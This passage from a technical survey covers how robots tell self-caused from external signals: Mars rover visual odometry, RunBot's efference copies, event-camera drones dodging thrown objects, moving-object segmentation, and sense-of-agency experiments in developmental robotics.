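Later rovers depend on visual odometry for nearly all their driving. Maimone, Patel and colleagues, in *Visual Odometry Thinking While Driving*, explain that Curiosity, which landed in 2012, has no other sensor that can measure how far it has slipped. It normally measures its position after every metre and corrects its course. Drivers can also set a maximum slip, beyond which the rover stops. When they choose slip checks instead of measurements every metre, the rover may drive up to 20 metres between measurements.

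The most recent figures come from Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, which covers Perseverance's climb out of Jezero Crater.

| Rover | Period | Use of visual odometry | Successful measurements | Typical speed while using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit | 2004 to March 2005 | 52 of 184 driving sols | 97% | 10 m/h |
| Opportunity | 2004 to March 2005 | 75 of 172 driving sols | 95% | 10 m/h |
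| Curiosity | 2012 to 2021 | 87% of driving | not reported | 46 m/h |
| Perseverance | 2021 to December 2025 | over 99% of 42.3 km | 99.83% | 93 m/h |

A measurement is successful if the program reaches an answer, even a wrong one, so Opportunity's error with the shadow would count as a success.

Perseverance is faster because it has a second computer and a chip for processing images. On 19 June 2025 it drove 411.7 metres, the record for one sol, with visual odometry running throughout.

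Engineers also found a way to speed up Curiosity. In the older procedure, the rover stands still while its program compares the images. In the newer one, it starts the next step immediately and the program compares the images during the drive, which lets the rover cover up to 1.75 times the distance in the same time. But it may drive two metres rather than one before the program detects that it is slipping.

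Visual odometry still fails on ground without visible detail. In late 2024, it failed 34 times as Perseverance crossed a uniform 75-metre stretch. According to Maimone and colleagues, these were 42% of all the failures in the mission so far, which implies about 80 failures in nearly 48,000 attempts. The failures ended the drives on the first two sols. For the third, the ground was firm enough that the drivers could risk switching off the rule that stops the rover after such failures and requiring only one successful measurement every 20 metres.

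A rover can measure its slip accurately and still lack the grip to climb. In autumn 2024, Perseverance started up a slope of 15 to 20 degrees whose appearance and steepness had suggested an easy drive. The soil was much looser than expected, and many drives ended early even though the drivers had raised the slip limits. They tried driving backwards and across the slope, and the rover eventually reached the top along the northern side, where rocks showed through the soil. At another site, slip exceeded 94% on slopes of about 20 degrees, and the scientists chose to go elsewhere.

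Small errors in visual odometry also add up over a long drive, because each measurement starts from the previous one. Perseverance can now correct them with a map made from orbit. In February 2026, after a 159-metre drive, it combined five pairs of images into an overhead view, found the matching place on the map, and updated its position.

### RunBot: subtracting the effects of walking

RunBot, a small two-legged robot at the University of Göttingen, uses copies of its motor commands more directly. *Efference copies in neural control of dynamic biped walking* (Manoonpong and Wörgötter, 2009) describes using these copies first to remove unwanted sensor signals and then to detect a slope.

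The robot has motors at its hips and knees and a weight on top that it can lean forwards or backwards. A boom keeps it from falling sideways. An infrared sensor pointed at the ground can distinguish a white ramp from a black floor because it responds more strongly to white. An accelerometer gives a strong signal when the robot falls backwards.

On its first attempts to climb the ramp, RunBot falls over backwards. The fall triggers a reflex that leans the weight forwards and changes the gait, but by then the robot is on the ground. It has to learn to make the same change when the infrared sensor detects the ramp. Six artificial neurons control the change, and each calculates

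output = ρ₀ × u₀ + ρ₁ × u₁

where u₀ is the signal from the accelerometer and u₁ the signal from the infrared sensor. The weight ρ₀ is fixed at 1, so a fall always triggers the reflex. The weight ρ₁ starts at zero and changes according to

rate of change of ρ₁ = μ × u₁ × rate of change of u₀

with μ setting the speed of learning. If the infrared signal is present when the accelerometer signal rises, ρ₁ increases. After a few falls, the infrared signal alone is strong enough to trigger the change in time. The robot then stops falling, u₀ stays at zero, and learning ends.

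Manoonpong and Wörgötter then made the task harder by putting white spots on the black floor, which produced the same infrared signal as the ramp. The robot's own steps also shook the accelerometer. Once RunBot had learned to react to white, it leaned forwards on level ground and fell.

They solved this with two forward models. The first passes copies of all the leg motor signals through a chain of 12 artificial neurons. Each neuron feeds its output back into itself, so it switches on at a high input and stays on until the input falls much lower. The first neuron switches on above 0.97 and off below 0.165, on a scale from 0 to 1, which removes rapid flicker from the motor signals. The others lengthen the pulses until they match the unwanted infrared signal, and the program subtracts the result. The second model, a chain of five neurons, does the same for the accelerometer, using only the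 signals that straighten the knees.

With both models, RunBot learned to climb a slope of 8 degrees after three to five falls and walked normally on level ground. It needed two falls to learn a slope of 4 degrees. For 12 degrees it needed four falls and a heavier weight on top.

Manoonpong and Wörgötter set the forward models' connections by hand, and only the connections that adjust the gait changed during the experiment. *Publication of neuronally motivated disturbance compensation learning methods on a multi-joint arm* (Wörgötter, Manoonpong and Schröder-Schetelig, 2008) describes another version for the same robot, in which a small network learned on flat ground to predict the acceleration caused by walking. The robot used the difference between predicted and measured acceleration to steady itself on changing slopes.

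It is hard to call the first experiment a separation of reafference from exafference, because the model based on motor signals removed signals caused by white spots placed on the floor, which Manoonpong and Wörgötter themselves call external noise. The model worked with spots 15, 30 and 60 centimetres apart, so it can hardly have predicted where each spot was. It probably acted as a filter that suppresses short infrared signals during normal walking. When the spots were less than 15 centimetres apart, their signal became continuous and the robot could not distinguish them from a ramp.

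### RunBot: detecting a slope from the gait

In the second experiment, the ramp was black like the floor, so the infrared sensor could not detect it. RunBot had to detect the ramp from its gait instead. Gravity slows the robot when it walks uphill, so each step cycle takes longer. This also changes the timing of the motor commands, because reflexes generate them from the joint angles and foot contact with the ground.

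A chain of artificial neurons turns the pulses that bend the knees into a steady signal. Suppose each pulse keeps the signal high for half a second. If a new pulse arrives every 0.4 seconds, the signal never drops, but if the pulses slow to one every 0.6 seconds, it drops for a tenth of a second before each new pulse. Another neuron inverts the signal, so a drop becomes a positive signal of a slope. The learning circuit uses this inverted signal instead of the infrared signal.

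RunBot learned to climb an unpainted 8-degree slope after two to five falls, about as quickly as it had learned the painted one. Its circuit compares the rhythm of the actual motor commands with an expected gait and does not predict any sensor readings. The expected gait is built into how long the neurons stay active. The commands reflect the ground only because they depend on the robot's sensors, so the circuit would detect nothing on a robot that sends the same commands at fixed times whatever the ground.

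### A mismatch with a fixed meaning

A mismatch between predicted and actual motor noise was a nuisance for ASIMO's speech recogniser, but on the rovers and in RunBot's second experiment, the gap between expected and measured motion is the information the engineers want. It also affects behaviour directly, since a rover that slips too much stops driving, and RunBot leans forwards when its steps slow down.

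In both cases, the designers decided in advance that the mismatch means difficult terrain. If somebody held RunBot back by its boom on a level floor, it would probably slow its steps and lean forwards as if climbing. A rover pulled backwards on a rope would register slip. The assumption is reasonable on Mars, where nobody can pull the rover, but it means the robot can't distinguish slippery ground from outside interference.

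The drivers of Spirit and Opportunity could also limit the changes in position and orientation that the program would accept. The program rejected any measured movement beyond these limits as a failed measurement. The rover's estimate of its position could therefore have omitted a sudden shove, even if the cameras had recorded it correctly.

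## A drone that detects moving objects while it flies

The programs on Spirit and Opportunity discarded image points that moved differently from the rest of the scene, because those points would have distorted the estimate of the rover's own movement. A drone needs those points to dodge a thrown ball. *Dynamic obstacle avoidance for quadrotors with event cameras* (Falanga, Kleber and Scaramuzza, 2020) describes a drone with four propellers that finds them within a few milliseconds. Its program removes the image motion caused by the drone's rotation, then looks for anything that still moves.

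### Event cameras

An ordinary camera records the brightness of all its pixels at fixed intervals. In an *event camera*, each pixel works independently and sends a signal, called an event, as soon as its brightness changes by a certain amount. An event consists of four numbers:

e = (x, y, t, p)

Here x and y give the pixel's position, t is the time to within microseconds, and p is +1 if the pixel became brighter and −1 if it became darker. Pixels that detect no change send nothing, so the computer has much less data to process.

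If the camera stands still in steady light, only moving objects cause events, so they are easy to find. When the camera moves, nearly every edge in view slides across the pixels and causes events too. Pellerito, Messikommer and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-aware Event Suppression for Event Cameras*, note that moving objects may then account for less than 5% of all events.

### From events to a dodge

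The drone's program works in five steps:

1. It collects the events from a window of a few milliseconds.
2. It shifts each event back to where it would have appeared if the drone had not turned since the window began. A gyroscope supplies the turning speed.
3. It calculates the average time of the events at each pixel and marks the pixels where this average is unusually late.
4. It groups neighbouring marked pixels into objects.
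5. It steers away from any object in the drone's path. The calculation treats the object as a source of repulsion and the destination as a source of attraction, so the program does not have to plan a whole path.

For a turn to the right, the correction near the centre of the image is

corrected x = x + f × ω × (t − t₀)

where f is the focal length in pixels, ω is the turning speed in radians per second and t₀ is the start of the window. With a focal length of 200 pixels and a turn of 3 radians (172 degrees) per second, the program moves an event 3 pixels to the right if it occurred after 5 milliseconds and 6 pixels if it occurred after 10.

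The average event time at each pixel shows which edges are still moving after this correction. Events from a motionless edge fall on the same pixels throughout the window, so in a 10-millisecond window their average time is about 5 milliseconds. A moving edge leaves a trail. If it crosses four pixels at a steady speed, it spends 2.5 milliseconds on each, and the events at the last pixel have an average time of 8.75 milliseconds. For a trail of N pixels, the average at the last pixel is 10 − 5/N milliseconds, so a longer trail gives a later average.

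According to *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), an earlier method worked in a similar way but estimated the camera's movement from the events themselves, using a four-parameter model. That estimate depends on identifying which events come from the motionless background, which in turn depends on how the camera moved. *Motion Segmentation and Egomotion Estimation from Event-Based Normal Flow* (2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem and solves it by starting with a rough model of the background and refining it in rounds. *Iterative Event-based Motion Segmentation by Variational Contrast Maximization* (2025) starts by assuming that the dominant motion belongs to the background, which could be wrong if a passing lorry filled most of the view. The gyroscope avoids the problem for rotation because its reading does not depend on the image.

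### Separating an object from a wall

Suppose the drone turns right at 3 radians per second while it flies to the right at 2 metres per second past a wall 4 metres away. An object at the same distance crosses to the right at 8 metres per second. Over a window of 10 milliseconds, with a focal length of 200 pixels, each movement contributes the following shift:

| Movement | Calculation | Shift in the image |
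|---|---|---|
| The drone turns right | 200 × 3 × 0.01 | 6 pixels left |
| The drone flies right | 200 × 2 × 0.01 / 4 | 1 pixel left |
| The object moves right | 200 × 8 × 0.01 / 4 | 4 pixels right |

Without correction, the wall shifts 7 pixels to the left and the object only 3, so a program that looked for the fastest motion would pick the wall. After the program subtracts the 6 pixels caused by rotation, the wall shifts 1 pixel to the left and the object 3 pixels to the right. If the object crossed to the left instead, it would shift 5 pixels to the left after the same correction. A threshold of 2 pixels separates the object from the wall in both cases.

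The correction ignores the drone's sideways flight because the resulting shift depends on distance, which a gyroscope cannot measure. In this example, the wall passes the threshold whenever the drone's sideways speed in metres per second is greater than the distance to the wall in metres:

| Situation | Shift after the correction | Result with a threshold of 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Wall 4 m away, drone flies at 2 m/s | 1 pixel | Correctly ignored |
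| Wall 1 m away, drone flies at 2 m/s | 4 pixels | False alarm |
| Wall 4 m away, drone flies at 8 m/s | 4 pixels | False alarm |
| Person 4 m away walks towards the drone's path at 1.5 m/s, drone flies at 2 m/s | 1.75 pixels | Missed |
| Object 4 m away moves alongside the drone at 2 m/s | 0 pixels | Missed |

A lower threshold would detect the person but cause more false alarms from walls. *Independent Motion Detection with Event-driven Cameras* (2017) describes the same problem on the iCub robot. The robot's eyes change position as well as rotate, so correcting only for rotation is unsuitable when objects are close.

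An object heading straight for the lens is also hard to detect, because its image grows but hardly moves sideways. If a ball 20 centimetres wide is 3 metres away and approaching at 10 metres per second, its edges move outwards in the image by 0.2 pixels in 10 milliseconds. This movement reaches 2 pixels per 10 milliseconds when the ball is about a metre away, a tenth of a second before it hits. Real throws are usually a little off-centre and curve downwards, which makes them easier to detect.

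Mistaking a nearby wall for a moving object does limited harm if the drone only has to avoid collisions, because it should stay away from the wall anyway. The mistake is more serious if the drone has to follow a person or fly through a narrow gap. It also means the residual contains image motion that the drone itself caused.

### Gusts of wind

A gyroscope measures the drone's rotation the same way whether the rotors or a gust of wind caused it. The correction uses no copy of the rotor commands, so it removes the resulting image motion in both cases. The iCub's correction did the same when an experimenter shook its torso.

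When a gust pushes the drone sideways without turning it, the gyroscope does not detect the motion. The wall shifts in the image just as it does during deliberate sideways flight, and the program makes the same errors.

### How well the drone dodged

The researchers first tested the camera and program without the drone, by throwing objects of various shapes and sizes towards the camera. According to the University of Zurich's *This Drone Can Play Dodgeball*, the program detected between 81% and 97% of them, depending on the object's size and the distance of the throw. Detection took 3.5 milliseconds. Drones with ordinary cameras typically need 20 to 40 milliseconds to process an image and react.

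They then flew the drone indoors and outdoors and threw objects at it. It avoided more than 90% of them, including a ball thrown from 3 metres away at 10 metres per second. One camera was enough when the program was given the object's size, because it could then calculate the distance from how large the object appeared. With a focal length of 200 pixels, a 20-centimetre ball spans 13 pixels at 3 metres, as does a 10-centimetre ball at 1.5 metres. The researchers therefore used two cameras for objects of unknown size.

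The ball takes 300 milliseconds to arrive. If the drone can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, it moves 44 centimetres before the ball arrives if it starts 3.5 milliseconds after the throw, and 34 centimetres if it starts 40 milliseconds after. This ignores the time needed to collect events and tilt the drone. The extra 10 centimetres could easily decide whether the ball hits a propeller. Scaramuzza's expectation that event cameras will let drones navigate up to ten times faster does not follow from the throwing tests, because a faster drone also needs more room to turn or brake. The success rate also does not include false alarms, in which the drone dodges a stationary object.

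*EVDodgeNet* (Sanket, Parameshwara and colleagues, 2019) had already used neural networks for the same task. The networks used one event camera to estimate how the drone and the objects were moving, and they worked on a real drone after training only in simulation. The drone dodged successfully in 70% of trials. Some trials involved several obstacles at once, unknown shapes or dim light, so the figure does not show that the networks were worse than the gyroscope method. The researchers also made the drone chase objects by reversing the steering rule.

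### Including distance in the prediction

Given the distance to each point and the camera's full movement, including its change in position, a program can also predict the apparent motion of a nearby wall. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* describes a later system that compensates for ego-motion in this way, using an event camera and a depth sensor.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DynOSeg*, apply the idea to ordinary video. For each pixel, their program calculates where the point would appear if nothing in the scene had moved, then measures how far the actual optical flow departs from this:

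residual = ‖measured flow − flow predicted for a motionless scene‖

For the wall 1 metre from the drone, the program predicts a shift of 6 pixels from the turn and 4 from the sideways flight. The wall does shift 10 pixels, so the residual is zero. For the object 4 metres away, the program predicts a shift of 7 pixels to the left, but the measured shift is only 3 to the left. The residual of 4 pixels comes from the object's own motion. The wall no longer causes a false alarm at any flight speed. However, if the program wrongly places the wall at 2 metres, it predicts a shift of only 8 pixels, and the residual of 2 pixels is again at the threshold.

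Han and colleagues do not use a fixed threshold. They pass the residual to a neural network together with the image and the depth estimates, and the network marks the moving objects. They tested different inputs on everyday videos and on driving videos. The score, out of 100, combines how well the marked areas overlap with the real objects and how well their outlines match:

| Input to the network | Everyday videos | Driving videos |
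|---|---|---|
| Optical flow, image and depth | 86.0 | 63.6 |
| Residual only | 55.4 | 61.2 |
| Residual and image | 83.5 | 65.6 |
| Residual, image and depth estimated separately for each frame | 78.6 | 63.3 |
| Residual, image and depth consistent over time | 90.1 | 73.0 |

Replacing the raw optical flow with the residual helped most in the driving videos, where the camera moves a lot. The residual alone scored low, which shows that the appearance of objects matters too. Giving the network depth estimated frame by frame produced worse results than giving it no depth, partly because the scale of the depth did not match that of the camera's movement, so the program subtracted the wrong amount from the optical flow.

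In a highway scene, an earlier program called SegAnyMo marked the road as moving. The road is a nearby static surface, like the wall beside the drone.

The subtraction takes less than half a millisecond on a powerful desktop graphics card at the lowest resolution tested. Measuring the optical flow takes 26 milliseconds and running the network takes another 20. Estimating depth and camera movement adds more time. As it stands, this method is too slow for a drone to dodge a ball as quickly as the gyroscope method allows.

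*Segmentation of Moving Objects During Camera Motion Using the OWL Function* (2026) handles combined rotation and sideways movement differently. It recovers a translation value for each part of the image. In computer-rendered scenes, these values are uniform across the stationary background, and moving objects stand out.

### Testing for false alarms

The videos in most test collections contain at least one moving object, so they are poorly suited to measuring how often a program mistakes camera movement for object movement. In *Moving Regions, Not Moving Objects*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a set that includes videos in which only the camera moves. Any pixel a program marks as moving in these videos is an error, and the researchers counted a frame as a false alarm if it had more than 20 such pixels. They used other videos from the set to score how accurately each program marked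 regions that really moved.

| Program | Approach | Frames with a false alarm | Score for moving regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegAnyMo | Follows points through the video | 93% | 43 |
| RoMo | Checks whether optical flow fits a motionless scene | 28% | 48 |
| GMOS-S | Combines learned 3D and object features | 7% | 70 |
| MoRSe | Compares two frames with one neural network | 0.75% | 78 |

Jin and colleagues' own program, MoRSe, learned to estimate the camera's movement as a side task during training. It does not calculate a residual or subtract a predicted flow, and it makes no explicit use of its estimate to find moving regions. Learning about the camera's movement still helped, because false alarms rose from 1.5% to 5.5% of frames in repeated runs when the researchers removed the side task.

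The researchers designed the test around their own definition of movement, which counts only the parts of an object that move between two particular frames. If a child stands still and lifts a hand, only the hand counts. A version of GMOS did better than MoRSe on three older datasets that label whole objects. MoRSe can miss very small movements, and it processes only 13.7 frames per second on a data-centre graphics card. At that rate, a ball travelling at 10 metres per second moves 73 centimetres between frames.

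### Faster learned methods for event cameras

Pellerito and colleagues, from the same Zurich laboratory as the 2020 drone, trained a network to separate events caused by the camera's own motion from those caused by moving objects. They argue that earlier methods without learning often perform poorly when the camera moves strongly, and that simple filters depend on hand-tuned thresholds. Their network uses only events, without a gyroscope, and produces 173 results per second on a consumer graphics card. On EVIMO, a collection of indoor scenes with up to three moving objects, it improved segmentation accuracy by 67% over the best earlier method.

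At 173 results per second, each result takes about 6 milliseconds. The object in the worked example moves about 1.7 pixels in that time, so its marked region would already be slightly out of date. The network therefore also predicts how the image will move, up to 100 milliseconds ahead, and the program shifts the marked region to match. The network uses only past events for this, so it could not predict a ball bouncing off a wall.

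The same network can remove the moving objects instead of the background. Pellerito and colleagues used it this way for visual odometry and reduced the error in the estimated path by more than a tenth.

Small drones cannot carry the hardware that most of these networks need. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the power consumption of typical onboard computers at 10 watts or more, about ten times what a very small drone can supply.

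### Obstacles that stand still

A drone also has to avoid trees and posts, which cause events only because the drone moves. A program that cancels those events perfectly also removes the evidence of the obstacle. Bhattacharya, Cannici and colleagues (2024), in *Monocular Event-Based Vision for Obstacle Avoidance with a Quadrotor*, kept the events and trained a network to estimate depth from them, since near edges move across the image faster than far ones as the drone flies past. Another part of the system turns the depth estimate into steering commands. They trained the system on simulated events, then adjusted the depth part with a limited set of real recordings. Using a single event camera, the drone avoided stationary obstacles indoors, outdoors and in the dark.

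## Robots whose noise prediction was proposed as a step towards a sense of agency

ASIMO's engineers judged a noise prediction by how much noise it removed. In 2016 a group of roboticists, including Guido Schillaci and Verena Hafner of Humboldt University in Berlin, and Bruno Lara, proposed using the prediction errors as well. If a robot predicts its own motor noise well and other noise badly, a large error suggests that somebody else is moving. Their paper, *Body representations for robot ego-noise modelling and prediction*, is subtitled "towards the development of a sense of agency in artificial agents".

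Schillaci and Hafner work in developmental robotics, where researchers try to make robots acquire skills somewhat as infants do. According to Georgie and colleagues, infants explore by moving their limbs and gradually learn which sensations follow from which movements. Some ability to tell self from other is present at birth. In an experiment by Rochat and colleagues, newborns turned their heads towards a touch on the cheek almost three times as often when the touch came from outside as when they touched themselves.

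The robotic version of this exploration is called *motor babbling*. The robot sends random commands to its joints and records its sensor readings. Nobody has to label the recordings, because each one pairs a movement with its effect.

### Listening to another robot's motors

The humanoid in the 2016 experiment learned its forward model with *self-organising maps*. Such a map is a grid of units, each of which stores a list of numbers, for example a set of joint angles. For each new reading x, the program finds the unit whose stored list w is closest. In the usual version of the method, it then moves that unit, and to a lesser extent its neighbours on the grid, towards the reading:

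new w = w + η × (x − w)

The learning rate η is small. If η is 0.1, a unit that stores an elbow angle of 40 degrees moves to 41 degrees when the reading is 50 degrees. After many readings, the units cover the postures the robot actually adopts.

*Hebbian connections* then join the maps for different kinds of information. Whenever a unit in one map is active at the same time as a unit in another, the program strengthens the link between them. If a certain elbow movement always comes with a certain whine, the link between their units becomes strong, and the program can use it to predict the noise from the movement. A map condenses many similar readings into one unit, whereas ASIMO's database stored every pair of movement and noise separately.

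Schillaci and colleagues tested the forward model with two kinds of input. In the coherent condition, the motor and joint information came from the movement that made the noise. In the incoherent condition, the robot stood still and listened to a simulated robot that was moving, so its motor and joint information did not match what it heard. In a review co-written with Schillaci and Hafner, Georgie and colleagues call the robot the "owner" of the action in the coherent condition and report that the noise was attenuated more strongly there. When the robot was only listening, the prediction errors were larger and the program removed less of the noise.

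For example, suppose a fast elbow movement normally produces the spectrum (2, 5, 1) in three frequency bands, and the microphone now measures (2, 6, 1). If the robot is making this movement, the program predicts (2, 5, 1), and subtraction leaves (0, 1, 0). If the robot is standing still, the program predicts no motor noise, and the whole (2, 6, 1) remains.

Any filter that depends on motor data should behave similarly. ASIMO's program would have chosen the template for a motionless robot and left another robot's noise in the signal. The method in *Ego-Noise Reduction Using a Motor Data-Guided Multichannel Dictionary* would have selected dictionary entries for the wrong motor state. The result therefore reflects the use of motor data more than this particular model, and it distinguishes such filters from those that use only sound, such as Transfer-DiT.

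The word "owner" also blurs the distinction between ownership and agency. The robot either moved or stood still, so its motor commands matched its joint readings in both conditions. A test of agency in the strict sense would need a third condition, in which somebody moves the robot's arm by hand. As with ASIMO's templates, a forward model that relied mainly on joint readings would still predict the noise well in that condition.

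*How do I sound like* (Pico, Schillaci and colleagues, 2016) is also about forward models that predict a robot's own noise. In 2017 the group used noise prediction to let a robot imitate movements. In principle, a robot with a forward model can predict the noise of each command it might send, then choose the command whose predicted noise is closest to what it has just heard. For example, if the model predicts (1, 1) for a slow turn and (3, 2) for a fast turn, and the microphone measures (3, 1), the robot should turn fast.

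This kind of imitation requires the predicted noise to match the actual noise well, even though another body made the sound. A match can therefore indicate authorship only if the prediction comes from the command the robot sent, not one it was just considering.

### Predicting what the arm looks like

In 2018, Lang, Schillaci and Hafner applied the same idea to vision in *A Deep Convolutional Neural Network Model for Sense of Agency*. They used the forehead camera of a NAO humanoid and two shoulder and two elbow joints of its left arm, and their model predicted the whole image. An earlier version by the group had run only on a simulated robot with two joints. It looked up the most similar stored examples and predicted how many pixels would change in each square of a 20-by-20 grid.

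The input is eight numbers, four for the arm's joint angles and four for the motor command. A neural network expands them through five layers into a coarse image of 8 by 8 cells, then doubles the width and height four times to produce a greyscale image of 128 by 128 pixels. The network predicts the arm's appearance using only these eight numbers, without a camera image as input.

For training, the robot carried out 500 random commands in front of a plain blue background, with its head turned slightly to the left so that the arm was in view more often. The camera took 30 images per second, which gave 23,945 examples, or about 13 minutes of movement.

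In the test, the robot carried out one random command in each of 20 trials, first with only its own arm in view and then with something else moving as well, for example a human hand. The program subtracted the predicted image from the actual one and averaged the absolute difference over all pixels. This table gives the average error in brightness levels, on the usual scale from 0 to 255:

| Trial | Only the robot's arm | Arm and outside movement |
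|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 trials | 15.3 | 27.3 |
| Largest difference (trial 16) | 10.8 | 34.0 |
| Smallest difference (trial 1) | 19.5 | 20.9 |
| Highest error for the arm alone (trial 18) | 27.1 | 30.9 |

The error was higher with outside movement in all 20 trials, and the difference was statistically significant in 18. In the other two, trials 1 and 18, the arm was so close to the camera that it hid the outside movement more than half the time. When Lang and colleagues kept only the images in which the movement was visible, those differences became significant too. The individual p-values, some of them extremely small, deserve little weight, because calculating them assumes that successive video images are independent measurements. The agreement of all 20 trials is better evidence, because the chance of it would be about one in a million if outside movement had no effect.

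A robot in use would have a harder task because it would have to judge a single movement without a second recording for comparison. With a threshold of 20.8, it would have classified 39 of the 40 recordings correctly by their average error. The exception is trial 18, where the robot's arm alone caused a larger error than the arm and outside movement together caused in nine other trials. But this threshold was chosen using these same results, and it leaves a margin of less than 0.1 on either side.

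The error also does not depend on movement. The network always predicts an arm in front of a blue background, so anything else in the picture counts as error, and a ball lying still would add as much as a waving hand of the same size and colour. An object that covers a tenth of the image and differs from the background by 120 brightness levels adds 12 to the average error, which is the average increase in the test.

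The inputs pose a more serious problem for the interpretation. Lang and colleagues describe four of the numbers as the intended motor command, but in the training data these numbers are the differences between the joint angles measured at one image and at the next. Adding them to the earlier angles gives the arm's current position. If a visitor moved the arm, the network would still draw it in the right place, and the error would stay low except where the visitor's hand appeared. The experiment shows that the robot's data can reveal something in view other than its arm, but does not test whether the robot can tell that it moved the arm itself.

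An older experiment by Michel and colleagues, described by Georgie and colleagues, comes closer to that test with a much simpler method. A humanoid made random arm movements and learned the typical delay between activating its motors and seeing something move. It then treated whatever moved after that delay as part of its body. An arm that a visitor lifted would not count, because no motor activation came before the movement. Georgie and colleagues consider the method too limited for a minimal self, because it compared only timing and did not combine vision with the sense of joint position.

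### Removing the arm from the view

Lang and colleagues also used the prediction to let the robot see past its own arm. The arm hides whatever is behind it, so removing it from the image leaves a hole that the program has to fill.

For this experiment, the researchers trained a second network on 9,446 images from 200 random commands, about five minutes of movement. A program compared each image with a picture of the empty background and turned the arm's pixels white and all others black. The network learned to predict this black-and-white mask from the joint data.

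The team then placed a round object, such as a red ball, in front of the robot and selected 20 movements during which the arm passed in front of the object. They used two methods to fill in the area where the arm was predicted to be. The first inserted pixels from a picture taken beforehand, with the object in place and the arm out of view. The second used a background image in which the program updated each pixel whenever the arm was not predicted to cover it.

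A standard circle detector found the ball in 28% of the original images, 80% of the images filled from the earlier picture and 76% of those filled from the updated background. Some failures came from the detector itself and others from errors in the predicted position of the arm. The prediction errors matter more with the updated background, because any piece of the arm outside the mask gets stored in it.

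Lang and colleagues relate the result to *object permanence*, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. The first method was almost certain to show the hidden ball, since it pastes in a photograph of it. The second has a memory of what the camera last recorded at each point. But if somebody removed the ball while the arm hid it, both methods would still show it, and if the ball rolled, the second would show it where it disappeared. The researchers leave moving objects for later work.

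### What the agency studies share with noise suppression

The 2016 noise experiment works much like ASIMO's filter, which also predicted motor noise from joint data. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) calls cancellation the straightforward engineering solution to ego-noise. It also says that the predictive explanation of sensory attenuation in people fits this solution well and influenced the work of Schillaci and colleagues.

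ASIMO also learned by self-exploration, since the half-hour of random movement that filled its database amounts to motor babbling. Developmental roboticists attach more importance to this stage because they want to know how a self could develop. Georgie and colleagues suggest measuring how attenuation changes as a robot gains experience. An inexperienced robot would probably predict badly, so its prediction errors would be as large for its own noise as for noise made by others.

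The new idea is to treat the prediction error as a sign of who acted. This information doesn't help with speech recognition, but it is useful to a robot that shares a room with people and other robots. The sign is ambiguous, though, because the error also rises when the model is poor, as it probably was for the arm close to the camera in trial 18. A robot could allow for this by learning how large its error usually is in each posture.

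Damage to the body can also cause prediction errors. Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, trained a robot with 12 joints to predict its own movement using a single camera on its body and no prior information about the body's shape. They list detecting damage and recovering from it among the uses of such self-models. If a leg breaks, the robot's predictions fail even though nobody else has interfered, so it would be wrong to attribute every error to others.

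In the noise and arm experiments, the researchers interpreted the prediction error, but the NAO robot did not act on it. A Mars rover that stops because its wheels slip makes more use of its prediction error than the NAO did. In *A match does not make a sense*, Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius object that even reliably classifying signals as self-produced or external would not amount to a sense of agency.

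Other roboticists are more hopeful about prediction. In *Understanding the sense of self through robotics*, Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska describe an emerging view that layered networks of predictive models, connected to suitable sensors and motors, can generate key phenomena of the self.

### Ego-Foresight: finding the robot in the picture

More recent work separates the robot from its surroundings to speed up learning. Reinforcement learning from camera images takes a lot of practice, and earlier researchers found that a program learns faster if it models the robot separately from everything else. They usually supplied a mask that marked the robot's pixels. *Ego-Foresight* (Nunes, Dehban and colleagues, 2024) lets the program find the robot without a mask, by treating whatever moves predictably when the program sends commands as the robot.

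A neural network first condenses a few camera images into a list of numbers, which has a large part for the scene and a small part for the robot. A second network then predicts how the small part will change:

next robot part = F(current robot part, next command)

It repeats this step for each planned command. A third network then generates the future image from the predicted robot part and the unchanged scene part. Training reduces the squared difference between the generated image and the one the camera later records.

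Since the scene part stays fixed, only the robot part can change the drawing. The robot part is too small to describe everything that might move, and its only new information is the commands, so the most useful thing it can learn is how the commands move the robot. If a ball rolls past, the commands contain nothing about it, so it stays roughly where it was in the drawing.

The inputs are the commands, whereas the NAO experiment used joint readings. The program also begins with motor babbling, because a robot pursuing rewards soon repeats a few useful movements and learns little about the others. Babbling improved the results, although too much delayed learning. Enlarging the robot part made the results worse, probably because the network then began to predict other things in the scene.

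Nunes and colleagues tested the method on 26 simulated tasks, from walking to handling objects. Added to a standard learning program called DrQ-v2, it improved the results on 21 tasks and worsened none. Added to TD-MPC2, which already predicts the effects of actions to plan, it improved the results on 8 of 10 tasks. On a combined measure of speed and success, the DrQ-v2 version also scored higher than a competing method that received perfect masks of the robot from the simulator. Because the tests were simulated, they do not show how well the method would work with real cameras and worn joints.

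The advantage was larger in tasks with tools. In one of these, the program extended the boundary of the simulated robot to include a hammer once the robot had picked it up, and the network predicted the hammer's movement together with the arm's. A fixed mask of the robot would have excluded the hammer. In another task, the robot pulled a door open, but the network predicted almost no movement of the door. Nunes and colleagues explain that the hammer's movement depends completely on the robot's, whereas the door and the arm do not move together consistently across attempts.

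This boundary is an odd one for a sense of agency, because the robot causes the door to open just as much as it causes the hammer to swing, yet the network treats the hammer as part of the robot and the door as part of the scene. The network learns something more like a flexible body image than a record of the robot's effects on the world. The prediction error is also used only to train the networks. When the robot acts, its control program receives the condensed description of the camera images and does not check whether the predicted movement took place.

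Wilkins and Stathis, in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, complain that AI research rarely distinguishes explicitly between self-caused and other effects. Their title suggests a comparison that would work better for the door. A robot that sometimes pulls the handle and sometimes does nothing can learn that the door opens only when it pulls. A door that opens by itself every few seconds would fail this test, even if the robot happened to be pulling each time.

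## Managing without prediction: robots that avoid or use their own signals

Robots that use motor babbling learn to predict the effects of their own commands. But a robot can also change the disturbance by moving differently. If its footsteps drown out a voice, it can step more softly or stop walking. James Garner and Matthew Egbert of the University of Auckland studied this possibility in *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli*. They simulated a robot with a disturbance that prediction and subtraction could have removed perfectly, then used an evolutionary search to see what solution would emerge.

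### A robot whose motors disturb its light sensors

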